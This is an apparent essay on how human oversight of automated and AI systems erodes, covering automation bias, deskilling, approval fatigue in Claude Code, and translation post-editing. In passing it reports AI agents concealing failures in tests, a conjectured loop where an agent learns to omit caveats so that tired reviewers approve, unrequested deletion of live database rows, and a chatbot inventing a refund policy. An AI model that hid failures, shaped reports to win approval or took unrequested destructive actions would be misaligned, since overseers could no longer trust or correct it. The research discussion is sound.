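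An operator taking over an automated plant needs practised manual skills, an understanding of how the plant behaves, and a sense of what it is doing at that moment. She gets all three from running it. An experienced operator moves the plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions. If she has only watched for years, she may overshoot, and then she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the correction. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

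Watching for rare faults is also hard. In Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, people watched a clock hand for occasional double-length jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concludes from such work that nobody can effectively watch a display for more than half an hour if little happens on it. This is somewhat too strong, since Mackworth's observers still caught most of the jumps, but the decline is a good reason not to rely on a person to raise the alarm. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

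Bainbridge calls the human monitor's task "impossible" for another reason. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no obvious standard for rejecting one of those decisions and can only ask whether it seems acceptable.

The first people to monitor an automated plant used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the automation was "riding on their skills", which their successors would never have had. She thought the most successful systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to intervene. She also noticed that deskilled workers insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status their work no longer justified, much like a caseworker paid for her signature.

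In her paper, she argues from earlier studies and from plants she knew. Unlike a plant operator, a caseworker in a benefit office can usually put a decision aside and read the file for an hour. That lets her recover her knowledge of the case if she realises she needs it, but an hour can't make up for two years of missed practice.

### An experiment with 27 radiologists

Psychologists distinguish automation bias from complacency, which means watching an automated system too little because it seems to be working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on both. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Experts were susceptible to both. Parasuraman and Manzey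 argue that attention is central to both, so telling a busy reviewer to be more careful is unlikely to help much.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

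| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The results can't predict how often this happens in hospitals, because real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and no patient depended on these ratings. The effect may not be limited to advice from machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

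Reviewers can also miss a problem because the system has not flagged it. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Pilots show the same tendency. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites simulator studies in which error rates reached about 55%, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the errors.

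### Why a better system's mistakes are harder to catch

When mistakes are rare, most of a reviewer's doubts are false alarms. Suppose a caseworker doubts 80% of the wrong drafts she reads and 5% of the right ones. If the AI system is 90% accurate, she doubts 125 of every 1,000 drafts, of which 80 are wrong. If it is 99% accurate, she doubts about 58, of which only 8 are wrong, so about six out of seven of her doubts hold up a correct decision. She will probably learn to trust her doubts less, and on most days she will be right to do so.

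Rarity also changes how people search. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

A more accurate system can still be better overall. Suppose the caseworker catches 80% of the mistakes made by a system that is 90% accurate, but only 20% of those made by one that is 99% accurate. In every 1,000 decisions, she misses 20 mistakes with the first system and 8 with the second. If a faulty update then lowers the second system's accuracy to 90% and she keeps reviewing it the same way, she misses 80 mistakes, four times as many as with the first system, which she watched more closely.

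NASA lecture slides describe the same trade-off in general terms: more automation helps more when it works and causes greater problems when it fails. The benefit office gains from the better system as long as the system's failures stay rare and ordinary, but loses if it has kept the caseworker mainly to catch a sudden breakdown.

### Do experienced doctors get worse without AI?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system was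 introduced, the date of a procedure determined whether the AI was on, so the doctors still did some procedures without it.

In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in their unaided procedures was 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%. This was also below the original unaided rate, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the difference could be due to chance.

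*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, mentions the study's random assignment and concludes that continuous exposure to AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability. But the study randomised only which procedures used AI after its introduction, not the comparison between before and after. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the study has no data on how long they took.

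Critics cited by Margondai and colleagues also point out that the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection has some force, but advanced adenomas are usually larger, so a decline in attention might affect smaller growths first. Budzyń and colleagues themselves note that the two centres with the highest initial rates saw the largest drops. Those centres may have had an unusually good few months beforehand.

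Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time to forget a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A hospital could reverse these changes much more easily than a real loss of ability.

A longer study found no decline in detection without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had already been finding adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved faster. This study was also observational, and a single centre may be unusual, but three years is a better test of lasting skill loss than three months.

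*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes an experiment that could show whether using a checking tool erodes reviewers' skill. An organisation would give the tool to its teams in random order, so that at any moment some had used it longer than others. Researchers would then compare how well the teams work without it, using cases with known answers or deliberately planted errors. They would also give some teams, chosen at random, extra practice. If the practice prevented a decline in skill, lost practice would be a likely cause of that decline.

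### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of AI, but most so far have covered short periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot that had been given the answers and the rest alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

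Part of this gap came from a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They had excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass that test by copying from the chatbot. In the second experiment, they tested everyone without AI beforehand. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems could be due to chance.

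In the second experiment, 61% of those offered the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so existing differences between the groups may partly explain the gap, although the groups had scored similarly beforehand.

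A session of about 15 minutes can't show that anyone lost a skill they had. The people with AI had less practice than the others, and their pay did not depend on correct answers, so some may not have tried once the AI was removed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar experiments and also concludes that they do not establish lasting skill loss.

The experiments may be more informative about beginners, who have yet to acquire the skill. In a study by Shen and Tamkin, 52 novice programmers learned an unfamiliar code library, some with AI help. Those with help understood the material less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and did not finish significantly faster. These programmers are in the position of Bainbridge's second generation, who would have to check a machine's work without ever having done it themselves.

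A manager may not notice a loss of skill while the AI is running. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with optional AI help and then without it. They consistently did better with AI than they then did alone. Without AI, those who had earlier asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

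### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies these findings to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal, follow a long plan as it unfolds, and judge each action the agent asks permission for. The requests are frequent and usually harmless, so she starts to approve them without much thought. As she follows less, she understands less of what the agent is doing and gets less practice in the work itself, so she is poorly prepared to recognise a dangerous request when one arrives.

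The paper also describes how careless approval could affect the agent. Suppose the agent can word the same mistaken refusal in two ways. A tired caseworker approves the draft 80% of the time when it mentions that nobody has checked the applicant's explanation, and 95% of the time when it leaves this out. If the developer treats her approvals as a sign of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent will leave it out more often. She then has even less reason to look closely, and her later approvals are even weaker evidence of good work.

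Mitchell and colleagues have good support for the claim that people over-rely on automated advice. They also cite studies in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents took shortcuts, such as assuming code was correct if it passed its tests. Their evidence that oversight causes a lasting decline in the overseer is much weaker. It comes largely from self-reports and from studies of other kinds of AI use, including the Polish colonoscopies and an experiment that measured brain activity while people wrote essays. None of it comes from tracking people who oversee agents and measuring whether they get worse at it.

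The training loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell and colleagues label it "potential" in their diagram. Related research makes it plausible. People prefer and trust overly agreeable chatbots, and some agents in tests have concealed their failures. But the paper does not show the whole loop operating in any deployed system. The loop requires a developer who trains on approvals, reviewers who approve what is easy to read rather than what is right, and no better signal to correct their mistakes. An office that trained its system on the results of appeals would weaken the loop, at least for the mistakes that people appeal. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people, which would reduce the influence of both careless and careful human approvals.

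### Adapting, letting skills go and learning from AI

Mitchell and colleagues reject the reassurance that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns pages for the user to assess, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to keep up. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Both points are reasonable, but neither is based on measurements of how people adapt to agents over months or years.

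Berger and colleagues reported some evidence that people can learn when to rely on AI if they find out which answers were right. General warnings seem less effective. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

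Another reply is that some skills can safely lapse. Few people would mind if caseworkers forgot how to calculate a payment by hand, as long as a reliable program did it and another program could check the result. Margondai and colleagues note that pooled studies of earlier technologies mostly provide evidence against harm. AI that stays on can also do more good than the lost skill did. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that AI increased detection whatever the doctor's skill, based on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the American veterans' health system. That study measured performance with the device, so it does not show that doctors can safely lose their unaided skill. They need it when the device is off, and to find what the device misses when it is on.

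The claim that AI can teach has the best experimental support. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Unrestricted help made them do worse on a later test without AI, but a version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, on recommending exercises, people did better on their own immediately afterwards if the AI had given contrastive explanations, which compare one option with another, than if it had explained only its own choice. The improvement among skilled endoscopists in Okumura's study also suggests people can learn from AI during ordinary work.

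These results concern people who had time to think about the AI's help or used tools designed to make them think about it. A caseworker could learn from a system that had her enter her own view first and then showed where its answer differed and why. She would need several minutes per case, and an office that bought the system to clear its backlog may not give her that time.

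## How organisations move from collaboration to approval to automation

An office can go from having caseworkers write every decision to having a system write letters that nobody in the office reads, without anyone choosing that outcome. Different people decide on the changes, and each sees only part of the evidence.

| Change | What makes it attractive | Who usually decides | What she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
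| Collaborating to approving | The system's first draft is often good enough to send | The caseworker herself | How much of each draft she has to rewrite |
| Approving to monitoring | Rejections are rare and waiting is costly | Her manager, or the software supplier through its default settings | The override rate and the backlog |
| Monitoring to nobody | Watching finds too little to pay for itself | Whoever sets the budget | What the monitors cost and how often they step in |

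Real organisations skip stages, go back to earlier ones, or keep different kinds of case at different stages. The figures in the next few paragraphs are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

A caseworker who collaborates with the system might take 20 minutes to write a letter, passing drafts back and forth. Alternatively, the system could write a complete letter, which she reads in 5 minutes. If it is no good, she goes back to collaborating. When a share p of the letters are good enough, the average time per letter is

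$$5 + 20(1-p)\ \text{minutes}$$

This is less than 20 minutes once p is above 25%, so switching saves her time even while most of the drafts are still unusable. When 80% are usable, a letter takes 9 minutes. She doesn't need permission to work this way, and her manager may not notice that she has become an approver. The calculation assumes that she recognises every bad letter in 5 minutes, and she has no easy way to find out how many she misses.

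An approver and a monitor can find the same mistakes, but the monitor finds them after the letter has gone out. Suppose every mistake is a wrongful refusal that costs a family $200 before a monitor reverses it, and waiting for approval costs each applicant $5. If caseworkers rightly reject 10% of drafts, approval prevents an average of $20 of harm per case and is worth the wait. If they rightly reject only 2%, it prevents an average of $4, which is less than the cost of waiting.

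The manager knows the override rate, but not how many drafts are wrong. Caseworkers may reject 2% because only 2% are wrong, or because 10% are wrong and they are too tired to notice most of the errors. Approval prevents only $4 of harm either way, so dropping it is reasonable. But if 10% of drafts are wrong, the office needs a better check than having the same tired people monitor instead.

If a monitor costs $300 a day and inspects 50 letters, each mistake she finds costs the office at least $600 when the system is 99% accurate and $6,000 when it is 99.9% accurate. Whoever sets the budget can see her salary and count her interventions, but can't tell from that count how likely a sudden breakdown is, although guarding against one may be the main reason to employ a monitor.

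### Competition and the cost of waiting

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that competition will push organisations from collaboration to approval to automation. A tool AI only gives information or advice, and people decide what to do with it, while an agent AI acts by itself. Some people have proposed making advanced AI safe by building only tools, so that a person approves and carries out every action, but Gwern thinks this arrangement would not last.

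Part of the argument is economic. Amdahl's law implies that an organisation gains more by removing a slow human step as the other steps get faster. The organisation may eventually prefer a system that is worse than the person in many respects but cheaper or quicker.

Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because being able to act lets them choose which data to study and which experiments to run. An agent can also do whatever a tool does by only giving advice, so it should never do worse. Gwern's proof holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. In a benefit office, the agent would gain some of that experience by making wrong decisions about real families.

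Advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs, went through a similar sequence. By Gwern's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to programs and chose among the moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now do nearly all of their work before the game starts, mostly by preparing openings.

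Chess players find out within hours whether their methods work, and those who keep worse ones lose. A benefit office doesn't face this test, because it has no competitors and a family it wrongly refuses can't apply to a rival office. Its backlog and budget create pressure to automate, and they reward speed much more reliably than accuracy. Gwern accepts that unusual situations, regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

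### When a better system makes people try less

Even without competition, a better AI system can lead the people who work with it to make less effort. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who chooses whether a person or an AI makes the final decision. The AI's choices fit the employer's aims more closely than the person's do. The person can learn more about the options only by making an effort, and she has less reason to do so when the AI will decide. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, likewise warns that giving AI systems too much authority can reduce people's motivation, even though the systems often handle unusual circumstances less well than people do.

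Suppose a caseworker would give up 100 minutes of her own time to prevent a wrong decision, and an 8-minute review catches every mistake. If the system is 90% accurate, a review has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a mistake, so it is worth 10 minutes to her and she does it. If the system is 95% accurate, a review is worth only 5 minutes to her, so she stops reviewing. Upgrading from the first system to the second therefore lowers the office's accuracy from 100% to 95%.

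Athey, Bryan and Gans find that an employer who needs a worker's effort is more likely to let her decide, and may deliberately invest less in making the AI reliable. A manager would find it hard to publicly defend buying a less reliable system, and doing so makes less sense as AI improves. Once a 99% accurate system is available, a 90% accurate one that keeps the caseworker alert can beat it by at most one percentage point, even if she catches every error.

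### The same pressure across institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument from competition to whole societies. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to companies that hand more control to AI. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI. Decision-makers in government and culture face similar pressure, and those who resist it are eventually replaced.

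They also describe a cycle that can begin before the AI is ready. If an office expects AI to take over casework in five years, it has little reason to train new caseworkers, and young people have little reason to learn the job. Five years later, few people can do the work, so the office needs the AI even if it is worse than promised.

Governments could protect human roles by law, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also argue that institutions have served people's interests partly because they needed people's work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. They believe this could lead to a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly to human extinction.

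The argument becomes more speculative as it moves from companies to states. A firm has an obvious reason to remove a step that delays its product, but it is much less certain that elected governments would let firms remove people from everything else. *Gradual Disempowerment* supports the claim about states mainly by reasoning about incentives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while reviewers still caught a good share of the mistakes, many organisations might stop at the approval stage.

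However, executives can feel competitive pressure to adopt AI even when it doesn't work well, as long as they believe their rivals benefit from it. In an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. Only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

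### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the shift from approval to automation in Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, so the programmer had to approve or reject its actions many times an hour.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and called the problem "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

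Many users were already removing permission prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) also reports that frequent prompts lead users to approve everything blindly or switch the prompts off, and proposes keeping people involved for sensitive access and final review.

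The same users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of Claude's proposals for how to carry out a task. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes the work in terms of what the user wants. Rejecting a plan also has little downside, since the agent can revise it.

Anthropic then tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

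| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check | 937 | 89% |
| Stopped by the check but approved by the tester | 800 | 76% |
| Stopped by the tester but allowed by the check | 6 | 0.6% |

If the testers and the automated check had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers would have added about 0.6 percentage points to the share stopped. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

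Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded the harm in each session and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

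On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. It remained opt-in for enterprise customers, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

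Anthropic ran these studies on its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had no code of their own to lose. Those who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in ways other than fatigue. The published comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command, safe or not, would have scored perfectly.

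The figures from real sessions are weaker evidence. Users chose whether to approve commands manually, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged harmless sessions more often when auto mode was on, auto mode would look safer than it was. The grader was also an AI model, which may have misjudged what users had asked for.

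None of these problems makes it likely that people were better than the automated check at reviewing individual commands. To match it, programmers protecting their own work would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

### A lost role or a broken check?

Programmers who once authorised every command now often let the agent run for hours. For most of them, the supplier made that decision. Individual users had been weakening the approval prompts one rule at a time, and administrators could already set auto mode for a whole company, but a new default also affects people who never considered changing the setting. Something similar would happen in a benefit office if a software update made the system send letters automatically unless the manager turned the feature off.

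Removing the approval prompts took away a human role, but one that had mostly stopped working. A user who stops one dangerous command in seven, and one in twenty by the end of a long session, provides little protection, and her presence may make others feel safer than they are. She keeps the work she still did critically, such as judging plans, and she can also forbid certain actions outright and review the finished code. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for her approval.

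Anthropic still recommends that people manually review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In an earlier post, it conceded that anyone who carefully approves every action is arguably worse off switching to the new default. Such people are not visible in the averages. A company with a reviewer this careful would do better to give her the dangerous cases than to switch her to the new default with everyone else.

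The experiment compared the automated check with frequent, mostly harmless prompts. It didn't test people who received only a few requests a day, each with a clear explanation of what could go wrong. The experiment gives a good reason to replace the old prompts, but it doesn't show that people can't be useful approvers.

Judging plans is not a permanent role either. Users reject 39% of plans because many plans don't suit them. If agents improve until users accept 97% of plans too, the case for removing plan approval will look much like the case for removing the prompts.

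### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a firm that automated and then changed its mind. Fortune (2024) reported that its chatbot handled two-thirds of customer service chats and did as much work as 700 full-time employees. Conversations took two minutes on average, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that cost had weighed too heavily in these decisions and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. The problem had not shown up in the company's early figures. Short conversations and fewer repeat inquiries can result from good service, but also from customers giving up.

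The reversal was small. Klarna had two new freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first". People had never disappeared from its customer service, since Klarna already used a few thousand through outside contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Siemiatkowski hoped that agents on flexible schedules would eventually replace those contractors, PYMNTS reported. Later that year, he said the AI was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive.

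Klarna's workforce has shrunk from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, and Siemiatkowski expects it to fall below 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. He expects people to keep the jobs that depend on relationships with retailers and other partners. Klarna gave customers back the option of talking to a person but continued to automate.

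Other firms have also reconsidered. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* repeats a CNBC figure that about half of the companies that replaced employees with AI went through a costly reversal. The figure is second-hand and may count firms that rehired a few people the same as firms that abandoned automation. The article gives more detail about IBM, which reportedly found that hiring fewer beginners left it short of experienced staff several years later and is now recruiting young people again. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same cycle, except that IBM noticed and changed course.

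A company can also automate routine work without laying off the people who did it. Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that could handle about 47% of customer service inquiries. It retrained many of its customer service employees as interior design advisers instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs. This worked because Ingka had other work to offer them that customers would pay for, and a benefit office may not have such work.

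Organisations remain liable for mistakes after they remove employees from a decision, which gives them another reason to keep people involved. Air Canada's chatbot once invented a refund policy for a customer. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's actions, but had to refund the customer $880. Payments of that size will rarely stop a large company from automating, though they would add up if the same error affected thousands of customers.

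### Will people's work become controlling AI?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades and people to remain in control. They compare it to electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to produce large gains in productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

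That estimate is now two years old. The comparison with factories also fits a first purchase better than a change to software that people already use. An organisation may take years to adopt an AI system and then lose a human step in one update. Anthropic introduced its new default for Claude Code a week after announcing it on 7 August.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Gwern about approval. They think requiring a person to approve every action either leads her to approve actions without properly checking them or puts the organisation at a disadvantage to less safe competitors. But they see many options between approving everything and leaving everything to the AI, including audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shutdown when something goes wrong. They predict that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and controlling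 how they do it, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines.

They expect market forces to drive most of this, since badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and leads the industry, while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Where the harm from poor safety falls on other people, they want regulation to make companies pay, as Catalini and colleagues do.

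A job can also survive even when AI can do its main task. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan observes that radiologists don't seem to owe their position to anything they are known to do better than AI, and suggests that jobs may not be "mere bundles of tasks". If so, radiologists could keep their jobs and still lose influence over individual diagnoses.

*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that needed their brains, so it is unclear what they would turn to if machines took over that work too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would control AI, but AI can do some of that as well. In Claude Code, an AI system took over controlling individual commands because people were bad at it, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list AI judges among the useful methods of control.

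Their prediction also depends on AI rarely being much more capable than a person using it. They make an exception for chess, where they think a human partner can do little better than defer to the program. The medical trials in which AI alone outscored doctors using it suggest there may be more exceptions, at least for tasks based on written cases.

People are more likely to keep the job of deciding what a system should aim for and what it must never do. They can do this at their own pace before the system starts, without having to spot one dangerous command among fifty harmless ones. But to set good limits, they have to know how the work goes wrong, and they learn that mostly by doing or checking it.

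## Machine translation: from translator to post-editor

Translators have already gone through most of these changes. Over several decades, many went from translating texts themselves to correcting machine drafts, which is called post-editing, and some now see only the sentences that a second machine selects for them. Post-editing began to replace translation from scratch in the 2000s and became standard for many kinds of text in the 2010s, according to Machine Translate's *Post-editing (human translation)*. Machines still translated much worse than skilled people then, but correcting their drafts was faster and cheaper than translating from scratch.

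| Stage | What the translator receives | What she does | What the client usually pays her for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation memory, from the 1990s | The source text, with old translations of similar sentences | Reuses or adapts the old sentences and translates the rest | Every word, at a discount where an old sentence matches |
| Post-editing statistical output, 2000s to about 2016 | A complete but clumsy draft | Repairs each sentence or starts it again | Every word, at a reduced rate, or her time |
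| Post-editing neural output, after 2016 | A complete, fluent draft | Compares each sentence with the source to find hidden mistakes | Every word, at a lower rate than for translation |
| Language models with quality estimation | The sentences a model has flagged as doubtful | Corrects those sentences | The flagged words, or her time |

A translation memory is a database of sentences people have already translated. Statistical systems built new sentences from phrases counted in millions of existing translations. Neural networks, which Google Translate began using in 2016, process a whole sentence at once and produce much smoother text. Many translators work with several of these technologies in the same week, and their pay varies by client.

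### The first post-editors

American government agencies were already paying people to post-edit machine translations in the early 1960s, mostly of Russian scientific texts. In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which those agencies had asked to assess the field, concluded that post-editing wasn't worth the money. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the committee's National Academies report, reports that Georgetown University's project had to resort to post-editing after eight years of work. The post-edited translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary ones and cost more.

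An Air Force unit paid about as much for machine translation as for human translation. Machine translation with post-editing cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while the unit's own translators cost $40 and outside translators cost $33, according to figures in the same National Academies report. The comparison favored machine translation, because its $36 left out overhead and equipment costs, while the outside translators' $33 included their company's overhead. Post-editing accounted for 31% of the cost of machine translation, or about $11. The National Academies found that post-editing also caused some of the delays, as did the queues that formed as each text passed through many separate operations.

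Readers' comprehension of physics papers was 13% lower with post-edited texts than with human translations, and they read 11% more slowly. With raw machine output, comprehension was 29% lower. One of the systems the committee sampled had translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "the maritime piglets" in a list of animals in a space experiment.

The committee also had 23 translators translate one passage of a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edit another, as the National Academies' *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation* describes.

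| | Translating, words a minute | Post-editing, words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Four fastest translators | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Four slowest translators | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| All 23 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

Post-editing slowed the fastest translators by 36% and sped up the slowest by about 60%. (The report gives 34% and 37%, which do not fit its own speeds. It seems to have divided the gains by the higher post-editing speed.) Some of this convergence would have happened anyway, because a few people in the fastest group probably had a good run on the first passage. But the gap narrowed a lot. The fastest group translated three times as fast as the slowest but post-edited only 1.2 times as fast. The committee concluded that post-editing would probably waste a skilled translator's abilities. A client has less reason to pay extra for an excellent translator if her advantage mostly disappears when she post-edits.

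Eleven of the twenty who answered the question said they would regularly post-edit for less than their translation rate. Only one of them would have earned as much per hour as before. Another would have accepted a third of the usual rate even though they post-edited slightly more slowly than they translated, which would have cut their hourly earnings by about two-thirds.

### Martin Kay's proposal

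American funding for machine translation largely ended after the ALPAC report. In *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (1980), the computational linguist Martin Kay proposed a different use of computers. He argued that developers had automated the step they understood least and then left people to fix the bad output.

He first explained why a fairly accurate machine saves so little work. Suppose a program translates 90% of pronouns correctly. If nobody knows which 10% are wrong, a person has to check them all, and finding and checking a pronoun takes much longer than correcting it. It therefore hardly matters whether the program is right 50% or 99% of the time. A sentence also requires many such decisions. If each is right 90% of the time, a passage with seven of them comes out entirely correct less than half the time:

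$$0.9^7 \approx 0.48$$

The program would become useful, Kay wrote, if it could point out the doubtful cases and people could trust the rest.

He proposed a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor under the translator's "tight control" that would start with simple aids and add more advanced ones as they became reliable. It would show the source text in one window and the translation in another. The translator could look up words, keep notes on terms, and change a term everywhere at once. Eventually she could tell the machine to translate a passage and to consult her whenever it met a particular kind of problem, such as an unclear pronoun.

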